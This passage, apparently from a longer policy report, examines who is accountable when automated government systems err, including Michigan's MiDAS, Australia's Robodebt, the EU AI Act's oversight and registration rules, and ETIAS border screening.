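Batchelder disagreed with the majority about when the harm occurred. She argued that people lost their rights when MiDAS issued the finding, because the notice disqualified them from benefits, demanded repayment and imposed a penalty. She said they could have sued that day, without waiting for the agency to take their money. Their only chance to be heard before then was the questionnaire, which did not contain the word "fraud", although earlier cases had long required accusations to be specific.

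She also thought that a jury should hear Moffett-Massey's explanation. Moffett-Massey, the director, had known that the forms might be deficient, had the final say over them and left them unchanged, yet she maintained that she had done nothing wrong and known of no wrongdoing. American courts normally leave it to juries to decide whether such testimony is credible. Geskey also said that other people had written the forms before he took over the policy group.

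The majority has a reasonable point that officials need fair warning before they pay damages personally, and no earlier case closely matched this one. But the majority gave the right to appeal more weight than it deserved in practice. The post office returned thousands of the agency's letters as undeliverable, and state auditors found that staff had left more than 90% of calls to the number on the notices unanswered. People who reached a hearing often had no information about the evidence against them.

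The majority answered that others were responsible for these failures. Because the court had to match each fault to a defendant, it could consider the questionnaires separately from the old addresses, and the notices separately from the unanswered telephones. For the person receiving the bill, they were all part of one procedure. This is what Dennis Thompson calls the problem of many hands, made more difficult here because some of those involved had already left the case.

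The court also chose not to decide whether the questionnaires were unconstitutional, since it was enough that the law had been unclear. An official who approves a similar form in the future could therefore argue that the law is still unclear. The plaintiffs got no damages from the agency's leaders, but they did get several years of sworn testimony about who had done what at the agency, which is more than most people in their position get.

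In January 2017 the state moved Moffett-Massey from the director's post to "special projects", according to the Associated Press. The state house Democratic leader accused the governor of waiting too long.

### The lawsuits that got money back

Two other lawsuits did more to repair the damage. The first, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015, four months before the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic findings. The agency announced a settlement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The settlement made its new practices binding, and the agency also agreed to suspend collection and review the old findings.

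This review cleared Cahoo in February 2017. MiDAS had charged her $34,475 over $7,095 in benefits, and a month before she was cleared, the agency had gone to court to stop her bankruptcy from cancelling the debt. By August the agency was refunding $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

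A refund does not compensate someone for losing a home or a car. The second lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages from the state itself. The plaintiffs filed it in state court in 2015 under Michigan's constitution, so they did not have to overcome the immunity of individual officials. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process.

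The state then settled for $20 million, and the Court of Claims approved the agreement in January 2024. According to Carr, about 3,000 people were to receive more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly claimed from them. That averages roughly $6,700 each, before any legal fees. Carr says the payment went beyond the earlier refunds to cover harm such as foreclosures, repossessed cars and damaged credit.

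*Bauserman* was clearly the better route for the people it covered, because they did not need to prove which official had approved the questionnaire or whether FAST had drafted it. But it covered only 3,000 people, about a tenth of the roughly 32,000 whom the agency probably cleared. Many of the others may never have lost money to the agency, though they had still lived with a fraud finding. State taxpayers paid for the settlement, and nobody had to explain why the agency had ignored Geskey's advice or CSG's suggestion that an examiner review each decision.

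### Contractors that follow federal instructions

FAST and CSG worked for a state, but a company that works for the US federal government has a further defence, established in a 1940 case, *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* The government had hired the company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the company had followed its instructions. A contractor loses this protection if it goes beyond its instructions or if the government had no legal power to give them.

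The U.S. Supreme Court returned to this defence on 25 February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO runs a private detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for ICE. Alejandro Menocal, who was detained there in 2014, sued on behalf of detainees at the centre. Under one policy, detainees had to clean the common areas without pay and could spend up to 72 hours in solitary confinement if they refused. Under another, they earned $1 a day for work such as cooking and laundry. Menocal argued that the first policy was forced labour and that GEO had unjustly enriched itself through the second.

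GEO said ICE had authorised and directed both policies. The trial judge read the contract and found instead that GEO had developed the rules itself and gone far beyond what the contract required. GEO wanted to appeal before a trial, claiming it shared the government's immunity from being sued.

All nine justices ruled against GEO. Justice Elena Kagan explained that immunity lets a defendant avoid a trial even if it broke the law, whereas the *Yearsley* defence works only if the contractor acted lawfully. GEO can still use the defence, but if the defence fails, it must wait until the end of the case to appeal. The federal government supported Menocal on this point. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result for a different reason, arguing that no public interest was important enough to justify an early appeal.

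The same test could apply to a company that supplies a federal agency with a scoring tool, although the ruling did not concern software. If Tomas's contractor had worked for ICE, it would have had trouble showing that the government had directed it to count a missed hearing as 20 points. It would have a much better defence if ICE had lawfully specified the 20 points in writing. Following an illegal instruction would not protect the company.

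A contractor therefore has good reason to get its instructions in writing, which could also help a victim find the official who gave them. But if the contractor wins because it obeyed a lawful order, the victim gets nothing from it and has to pursue the government, which is immune from damages claims unless Congress has allowed them. Menocal avoided that outcome at the first stage because GEO could not point to an order. Twelve years after his detention, the Supreme Court had ruled only on when GEO could appeal, and sent the case back for a trial on whether the work rules were legal.

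## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the rules adopted after it

Michigan's software spread three months of wages evenly over 13 weeks. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink offices, did the same with a whole year's income and on a much larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, it used averaged tax data to demand money from people it believed it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The averaging was unlawful. The scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

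Since then, a royal commission, a public service inquiry and an anti-corruption commission have examined individuals' conduct, which is probably more than most governments have done to establish who was to blame for a piece of software.

### Dividing a year's income by 26

Welfare benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office gave Human Services a person's earnings for the whole year, so the software divided that figure by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink.

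Suppose a woman called Priya works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and lawfully claims benefits from January to June, when she earns nothing. The software calculates

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. It has moved half of her income into months when she had none.

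A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone who earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would lose A$450 of the benefit. The software would therefore calculate that Centrelink had overpaid Priya by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. An average can be too high for some fortnights and too low for others, but Human Services raised a debt only when the averaged assessment was higher than the reported income, so the errors did not cancel out.

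Before Robodebt, Centrelink used its legal powers to obtain payslips or bank statements if the figures did not match. Under the scheme, Priya would have to find them herself, possibly years later, and Centrelink would use the average if she could not.

Robodebt's software used fixed rules, not machine learning, so nobody could claim that its behaviour was unpredictable. The scheme is still relevant here because it had problems that people fear from more advanced systems. It produced accusations far faster than officials could check them, and the people accused had to prove them wrong.

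### What happened to the legal advice

In June 2014 Human Services set out the scheme in an internal minute that did not mention the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers for advice. In November 2014 they said that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 Human Services itself told its minister, Marise Payne, that the scheme might need a change in the law.

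By the time the proposal went to Cabinet, it no longer included that warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would no longer involve averaging, although he knew it still would. The revised proposal described averaging as a last resort after a manual investigation.

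The department's own figures showed that this was impossible. According to the technology magazine Information Age, the department expected 867,000 "interventions" over three years, or about 289,000 a year, but Withnell knew that it could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, or about one for every ten cases. Dividing the number of cases staff can investigate by the total number of cases is a good first test of any agency's claim that a human checks every case.

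Human Services also left its own lawyers out of the scheme's development. At Social Services, Kimber, one of the two officials Withnell had misled, questioned in late 2015 and again in 2016 whether the department should warn its minister that the scheme might need legislation.

### Who could have stopped it

Ministers had the power to end Robodebt once it was running. The Royal Commission found that the scheme would probably have ended if Christian Porter, then the social services minister, had promptly asked for advice on its legal basis in early 2017, according to AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme*. Porter says he acted in good faith on the advice he received. Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, knew by January 2017 that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. He made some improvements but would not consider changing its basic features.

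In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Like Tomas's case officer, he could correct individual results but could not change the formula. Human Services did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and helped only the people who had brought the cases.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also began examining the scheme in early 2017. When the Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, left out the advice from 2014. She later claimed that it concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging. An ombudsman is a forum in Mark Bovens's sense, but this one depended on the department for the facts.

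In March 2019, Renée Leon, by then secretary of the Department of Human Services, its most senior official, told the Ombudsman that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". Leon has said that Stuart Robert, the responsible minister from May 2019, at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme, according to The Canberra Times' *Prime Minister calls robodebt scheme a 'gross betrayal and a human tragedy'*. Robert says he worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme down. In November 2019, five years after the first advice, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not lawfully raise a debt from averaged income alone.

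Contractors played only a minor part. Human Services devised the formula itself, so no supplier had hidden it from the officials who relied on it. The department hired the consultancy PwC in early 2017 to help with operational problems and used private debt collectors to pursue some of the money.

### Twelve officials and two names

Holmes's report, published in July 2023, criticised several ministers and officials by name. She put her recommendations for further action against individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing any later court case. The recommendations went to bodies including the federal police, the anti-corruption commission and the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees.

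The public service inquiry examined 16 current and former officials. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 of them had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Forty-two of these breaches were failures to act with care and diligence, and seven involved giving false or misleading information.

The commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, named only two of the 12 people, both former secretaries of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell, Leon's predecessor, committed 12 breaches. According to de Brouwer's statement for the Australian Public Service Commission, she failed to ensure that the department sought legal advice in 2017 and allowed a culture that prevented it from properly considering problems with the scheme. She also had averaging restarted in August 2017, when she knew or should have known that the debts might be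 wrong. The inquiry did not uphold allegations that she had misled Cabinet or ordered staff to stop preparing legal advice. Leon's 13 breaches included misrepresenting the legal position to the Ombudsman and failing to act quickly when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion on the scheme's legality.

De Brouwer gave several reasons for keeping the other ten anonymous. If named, they could lose their current jobs even if their conduct had deserved only a reprimand. He also said that people should be able to rebuild their careers, and that officials in future inquiries might cooperate less if they feared exposure. He argued that secretaries were different because they had great power and the public could have identified them from the findings anyway.

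The argument about proportion is a good one for junior staff, but anonymity also prevents anyone outside the inquiry from connecting a finding to a decision or questioning the official concerned. For example, the taskforce describes an official who deliberately altered a document for senior colleagues to create a false impression, but it does not say which document or what happened next.

The penalties depended heavily on whether someone still worked for the government. Current employees received reprimands, fines and demotions, although one retired before any penalty took effect. The inquiry had no power to penalise people who had left, some of whom might have been dismissed if they had stayed. They only have to disclose the finding, if asked, when they apply for public service work in the following five years. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to settle whether the commissioner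 could investigate former secretaries.

Many of the senior officials blamed their peers, their superiors or their junior staff, or said they had been too busy. The taskforce accepted that no one person was accountable for the whole scheme, but insisted that leaders remain accountable for work they delegate. In effect, it followed Dennis Thompson's approach of judging each person's contribution separately.

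### Two findings of corruption and no prosecution

In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) initially declined to investigate the six people referred to it, saying that the Royal Commission had already examined their conduct thoroughly. Many people complained. The NACC's independent inspector then found that its commissioner had declared a conflict of interest but had not withdrawn sufficiently from the decision, as the NACC acknowledges. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the matter and decided in February 2025 that an investigation was in the public interest.

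The commission published its findings in March 2026. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four: Campbell, the officials Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, and Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister.

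The commission did not refer either Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because its best evidence was inadmissible in a criminal trial. Investigators could compel both to answer questions, but prosecutors could not legally use those answers against them. Withnell told the investigation that he had always known the scheme involved averaging and had drafted the changes that suggested otherwise. The commission concluded that without that testimony, a court would have had reasonable doubt about his role and what he was thinking at the time.

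Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* describes this protection as the normal trade-off for forcing people to incriminate themselves. It is probably worthwhile if they would otherwise stay silent. But a government has to decide early whether it mainly wants an explanation or a conviction, because pursuing one can make the other impossible to get.

The findings on Morrison differed because the two inquiries applied different standards. The Royal Commission found that he had "allowed cabinet to be misled" by presenting the scheme without establishing whether it needed new legislation, which he disputes. The anti-corruption commission decided that he had been entitled to rely on his department's advice. Both can be right, since a minister can fail to ask an important question without acting corruptly. De Brouwer had told public servants that saying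 "but I wasn't told" was not good enough, although for a minister it was enough to avoid a finding of corruption.

The government released the sealed chapter the same week, and Attorney-General Michelle Rowland told parliament that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission had finished. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In 2017 Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, although she had already agreed to a payment plan.

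### The compensation

The first class action was settled in 2021, and the settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022 on top of refunded and cancelled debts. In September 2024 the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed against that settlement, relying on what the Royal Commission had uncovered about what officials knew of the scheme. The government agreed to pay more, and the Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

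Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at A$475 million, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily (2026), so the average payment would be A$3,800. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, and those who missed the May 2026 registration deadline get nothing from the new fund.

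The Royal Commission's explanation helped these claimants get a remedy, even though it led to no prosecution. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government, which taxpayers paid, at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme had recovered. Some people who received debt notices had gone without food, and some had taken their own lives.

### Whose decision is it if a computer makes it?

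Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, added in 2001, allows the immigration minister to arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make certain decisions, including decisions about visas. A program's decision legally counts as the minister's own, even if the minister didn't know about it when it was made.

This gives the applicant a decision to challenge and an official who has to defend it, so the government cannot say that nobody decided. But the minister never saw the file and had no reasons of their own. The section also attributes every such decision to the minister without identifying the official who wrote or approved the rule.

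A companion section lets the minister replace a decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program was not functioning correctly. This power would not help with a mistake like Robodebt's, because the averaging software worked as its designers intended.

Social security law contains a provision like section 495A, under which a program's decision counts as a departmental secretary's. That provision could not make Robodebt lawful, because a secretary had no power to use an average to decide that Priya owed A$5,850, and neither did a program acting in the secretary's name.

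The second answer comes from *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, which the Full Court of the Federal Court decided in 2018. A tax official entered details into a computer template, which generated a letter offering to accept about A$839,000, including interest, from a taxpayer called Pintarich. He paid that amount, but the tax office later said the letter was a mistake and he still owed further interest.

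Two of the three judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never concluded that the tax office should cancel the interest, so the letter did not record a decision and Pintarich could not rely on it. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought automated systems were changing what people could expect a decision to involve, and that an agency should not be able to send something that looks like a decision and then disown it.

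The majority's reasoning creates problems for people dealing with an automated agency. The agency may be able to withdraw a computer's mistake in someone's favour because no official meant it. People harmed by a mistake may also struggle to use a right of appeal that applies only to "decisions". Later courts could limit the ruling, since it concerned a template letter that an official had started rather than a fully automatic system.

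A provision such as section 495A avoids the problem by treating someone as the decision-maker, whether or not anyone thought about the case. Where no such provision applies, *Pintarich* suggests that there may be no decision. Neither rule would help Priya identify the person who chose to divide by 26.

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted the idea, and the Attorney-General's Department began a public consultation in November 2024. Progress since then has been slow. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

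A narrower change is due on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. Priya could then learn that Centrelink automates some debt decisions, but not necessarily whether a program had made hers.

### Accountable officials and use case owners

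The government has moved faster on internal rules. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. As in the first version, from 2024, each agency has an accountable official, who answers for how the agency carries out the policy as a whole. The new version adds an accountable use case owner for each covered use of AI. Both are named accountable officials in the sense used here, but only the owner answers for a particular system.

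An agency must list its covered uses in an internal register and complete an impact assessment before it deploys any of them. The assessment covers fairness, safety, privacy, transparency, security and human-centred values. Agencies must also train all staff in the basics of AI, set up a process for dealing with AI incidents, and give staff and the public a way to report safety concerns. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), the first new requirement took effect on 15 June 2026 and the rest are due in December 2026. It is therefore too early to judge how well the owners do their job.

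A use is covered if it meets any of the criteria in an appendix to the policy. The appendix also lists areas of use that are not automatically high-risk but are more likely to need careful assessment.

The policy binds government departments and most agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. It encourages, but does not require, legally separate government bodies to follow it. The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community are exempt, though they may adopt parts of it. The immigration department, Home Affairs, is exempt only in its intelligence role (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025), so the policy covers its work on visas and detention. A tool that predicts which travellers are dangerous could plausibly count as either border control or intelligence, and the policy would require it to have an owner only if it counted as border control.

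The public may struggle to find out who the owners are, because the register is internal and neither the policy's overview nor the agency's announcement of the new rules mentions publishing their names. Neither document sets out a penalty for an agency that fails to appoint an owner or skips an assessment. An official who ignored the policy might face discipline under the code of conduct, which still applies. But the policy is not a statute and, like the American rule on risk acceptance, gives the public no right to sue over a breach.

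### Would an owner have stopped Robodebt?

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that if Human Services had sought competent, independent legal advice before submitting the Robodebt proposal, Cabinet would very likely have either rejected it or required a change in the law first.

A use case owner might have helped. An honest assessment of fairness would have had to consider people like Priya, whose case can be worked out in one line of arithmetic. Front-line staff, whose superiors ignored their concerns, would have had an official channel for raising them. When averaging restarted in August 2017, one identifiable person would have had to defend it.

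But the policy might not have applied to Robodebt. It uses the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Dividing by 26 probably doesn't count as inference, just as ICE's points formula may fall outside the American definition.

If the policy had applied, the department would probably have chosen an owner from the part of the organisation that wanted the scheme. Withnell, the general manager for "business integrity", would have been an obvious candidate. He would then have supplied the facts for the impact assessment, the same facts he misled Social Services about. When an owner has a stake in the project, somebody outside it needs to check the owner's answers.

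Robodebt also had an accountable person already. As secretary, Campbell was her department's "accountable authority" under public finance law, and de Brouwer cited that status when explaining why he was naming former secretaries. Being the accountable authority did not lead her to seek legal advice in 2017, although it gave the inquiry someone to question in 2024.

The agency's list of subjects for the impact assessment does not include whether the use is lawful, the question that would have ended Robodebt. If the rules had required an owner to obtain independent legal advice, attach it to the assessment and send both to the Ombudsman, the owner would have been much more likely to stop the scheme. Wilson could not then have quietly left the advice out in 2017. Without such a requirement, the main effect of the rules would probably have been that the Royal Commission found Withnell's name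 sooner.

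## European Union law on AI at borders

The European Union regulates AI by statute, whereas Australia's rules on accountable owners are internal government policy. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds both the companies that make AI systems and the agencies that use them, and regulators can enforce it with fines. Nearly all the duties fall on organisations. An agency must choose people to oversee a system, but it does not have to designate an official who is accountable for the decision to use it.

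The closest equivalent to the American signature for risk is the manufacturer's signature on a declaration of conformity. A company must issue this declaration before it sells a system that the Act classes as high-risk, and the declaration must give the name and function of the person who signed it. That person vouches for the product but has no control over how an immigration agency uses it.

### Who counts as the provider

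Under the Act, the "provider" of an AI system develops it, or pays someone else to develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions. A public authority can therefore be both provider and deployer. Michigan's unemployment agency, which hired FAST to build MiDAS and ran it as its own system, would probably have been both if the software had counted as AI, in which case it could not have treated testing as the contractor's legal duty.

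If the tool in Tomas's case used machine learning, so that it clearly counted as AI, and the contractor sold it under its own brand, the contractor would be the provider. It would have to manage the tool's risks, check its training data, write instructions and confirm before the sale that the tool met the Act's requirements. For most border tools, the provider can do that last check itself, because the Act provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems on this part of its list. When the Act was still a draft, Chatham House accepted that independent review of every AI system would be impractical but thought it crucial in asylum cases.

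Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a purpose that makes it high-risk. An immigration agency that set up a general-purpose chatbot to assess asylum claims would become the provider of a high-risk system.

The legal effect of Tomas's agency lowering the detention threshold from 70 to 60 is less clear. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the contractor's instructions let customers choose any threshold between 50 and 80, the agency would remain a deployer. If the contractor had tested the tool only at 70, the agency might become the provider. This gives agencies an incentive to leave faults alone, because an agency that rewrites how the tool treats undelivered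 summonses could take on far more legal duties than one that does not.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, at least makes it easier for a new provider to learn what it has taken over. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, and it can be fined if it refuses. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, so Tomas's contractor might still try to keep its 20 points confidential.

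### What counts as high-risk

The Act's strictest duties apply to the uses listed in its third annex. Four of these concern migration: lie detectors and similar tools; assessments of the risk a person poses; help with examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits; and systems that detect or identify people, except for checks of travel documents. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* explains that people in these situations are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide.

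For law enforcement, the list of high-risk uses reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I* includes lie detectors, tools that evaluate evidence, profiling during investigations, and predictions that someone will become a victim or commit an offence. The list also includes AI that helps a judge research the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. A separate entry covers decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, so it would include a version of Robodebt that used AI.

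A tool on the list can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk. *High risk AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the example of a system that does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision. The provider makes this judgement itself, as the Department of Homeland Security did for ELITE, and must document it. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that only put addresses into a standard format might qualify for the exemption in Europe, but one that evaluated where each person was likely to be living would have a much weaker claim.

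Two other limits matter more. The Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their output, so, like the Australian policy, it may not cover a fixed formula. It also excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

### What the human overseer must be able to do

The Act divides human oversight between the two organisations. The provider has to make oversight possible. Under *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Tomas's case officer saw only a number and the word "detain", which would hardly be enough for her to interpret the result.

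The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose human overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments left this requirement unchanged. They did soften a more general duty to train staff in AI, which now does not require an organisation to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review, but the agency would have to argue that fifteen minutes was enough support for a decision to jail someone for two months.

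Article 26 also gives deployers some of a system owner's duties. A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. The Act does not specify which official must order the suspension. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for many of the harms described earlier, since Michigan was still taking Kristen Mendyk's money more than two years after its software had accused her.

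### Two people for a face match

The strictest oversight rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing them with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not cover an airport gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo.

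A second check can greatly reduce the number of wrong matches that get through. If each reviewer misses 20% of them, one reviewer working alone would let through 20 out of 100. Two reviewers who made their mistakes independently would both miss only four. If the second simply copied the first, 20 would still get through, so the Act's requirement of separate checks is important.

The second check can also increase the number of correct matches that are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects five in 100 correct matches, two reviewers would reject almost ten between them. At a busy border post, the extra reviewer might have to leave another queue to do the check.

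Article 14 allows EU or national lawmakers to waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception covers the officials most likely to detain someone because of a match, and Article 14 gives no criteria for what is disproportionate. A country that used the exception could let one officer act on a doubtful match, as happened to M-J-M-A- in Oregon. Article 26 separately forbids police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a face match made after the event.

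### A rights assessment and a closed register

Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk AI, Article 27 requires it to assess the effect on fundamental rights. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the regulator. Unlike the American memorandum, Article 27 does not require an independent reviewer inside the agency or an official who accepts the remaining risk. Since July 2026, agencies have been able to reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. This saves work, but an agency can rely too much on one assessment, as the Home Office did when it tried to use IPIC's for its tagging tool.

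Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk AI in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider has not registered. For policing, migration, asylum and border control, these entries go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can read. These entries also omit the summary of the rights assessment that other public bodies must provide.

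Governments can fairly say that a detailed public register would help smugglers and fugitives. That is a good reason to hide a detection threshold, but a much weaker reason to hide an agency's use of software to assess asylum claims. Under Article 26, applicants should at least be told that the software helped to assess their claim, although different rules apply in law enforcement. Even after being told, they could not look up the system, its maker or its risks. An equality body could ask the regulator for documents on their behalf, and the 2026 amendments require the regulator to respond without undue delay.

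### The dates now in force

The rules for listed high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Type of system | Date it must comply |
|---|---|
| New high-risk systems for policing, migration, justice or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' systems introduced before then, if their design does not change significantly | 2 August 2030 |
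| AI in the EU's large border and justice databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025, apart from some added this year. The last row of the table is based on a summary of Article 111 by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases of visa records, asylum seekers' fingerprints, police alerts and travellers' entries and exits. Some of the AI that affects the most people at Europe's borders may therefore be among the last to comply with the Act.

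The 2030 date for public authorities also covers later copies of an existing product. If a company lawfully sold a risk tool in 2027 before the rules applied, it could sell an identical copy to another border agency in 2029 without first meeting the new requirements.

### One application to ETIAS

The next large database is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). It will screen people who can visit Europe without a visa, including Americans, Britons and Colombians. They will need ETIAS authorisation before travelling to any of 30 countries.

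Suppose Lucía, a 23-year-old Colombian waitress, wants to visit her sister in Madrid. She fills in an online form with her name, address, parents' first names, education and occupation. She must also disclose criminal convictions, travel to war zones and any recent order to leave a country. Under the ETIAS Regulation of 2018, software will compare her answers with European police and migration databases, records from Europol and Interpol, and a watchlist. Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* that the watchlist includes people suspected of terrorism or serious crime and people whom the authorities have reason to believe will commit such offences.

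The software will also apply screening rules, which check for combinations of characteristics that officials associate with security, health or illegal immigration risks. A rule can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation, but it cannot be based on sex or age alone. For example, a rule might flag young restaurant workers from Lucía's city because people like them have often overstayed.

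If nothing matches, the software grants permission, normally within minutes. Otherwise, it reports a "hit". Staff in the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, then have 12 hours to check whether the hit corresponds to the applicant. If it does, or they are unsure, an official in a national unit takes over. The country whose data produced the hit normally handles the case, but Lucía's hit came from a rule, so her case goes to Spain, where she plans to stay first.

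The Spanish official must assess her individually and may not refuse her automatically because she matched a rule. According to Austria.info's *ETIAS*, a decision should take no more than four days, plus up to 14 if the official needs more information or 30 if they invite her to an interview. The official has less freedom with some other hits and must, for example, refuse an applicant who is the subject of an entry ban alert.

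### Who answers for a wrong hit

If the Spanish official refuses Lucía's application, Spain is formally responsible. The refusal must identify the authority that made it and give the ground, such as a risk of illegal immigration. Lucía can appeal in Spain under Spanish law. She can also apply again, and the earlier refusal must not lead automatically to another.

Who could have prevented or corrected the error depends on where it arose. If the software confused her with a wanted woman of the same name, Frontex's staff and then the national official should have noticed. If a German alert about her was out of date, German officials must correct it. If the screening rule was bad, the Central Unit is mainly responsible, because it writes and revises the risk indicators. The Commission defines the risks the indicators are meant to address, and a board of national and Europol representatives advises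 on the indicators.

If Lucía appealed, a Spanish court could overturn only the refusal. The rule would go on flagging other young restaurant workers, just as Robodebt continued after tribunal members had cancelled individual debts. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU agencies, could question Frontex about the rule, but Lucía may not know enough about the rule to complain. She could claim compensation for unlawful use of her data from the country or agency responsible, if she could work out which it was.

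eu-LISA is responsible for developing and running the software. Its record with contractors is a warning of how hard it can be to control a supplier. The agency is suing the consortium it first hired for the central part of the Entry/Exit System, which records when travellers arrive and leave. It says the consortium "missed all milestones", according to Biometric Update's *EU plans new digital travel app as part of new system*, and has replaced it.

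### Whether ETIAS has started

ETIAS had not started by early December 2026, as Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Reise-App* confirms, so nobody has yet received a wrong hit from it. The EU had planned to launch it in 2021. In August 2026 the official website dropped the latest target, the last quarter of the year, without giving a new one, according to Gulf News' *ETIAS pushed back again, Europe gives no new launch date*. *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) partly attributes the delay to technical problems and long queues at the Entry/Exit System.

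ETIAS now looks likely to launch in 2027. Poland is planning for April to June, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. Any AI in ETIAS will have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act, but only if the system starts before 2 August 2027. It is unclear whether the screening rules will count as AI, because comparing an application with a fixed list of indicators may involve no inference. If they do count, they cannot be exempt as a minor tool, because the ETIAS Regulation defines them as profiling.

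### When most matches are wrong

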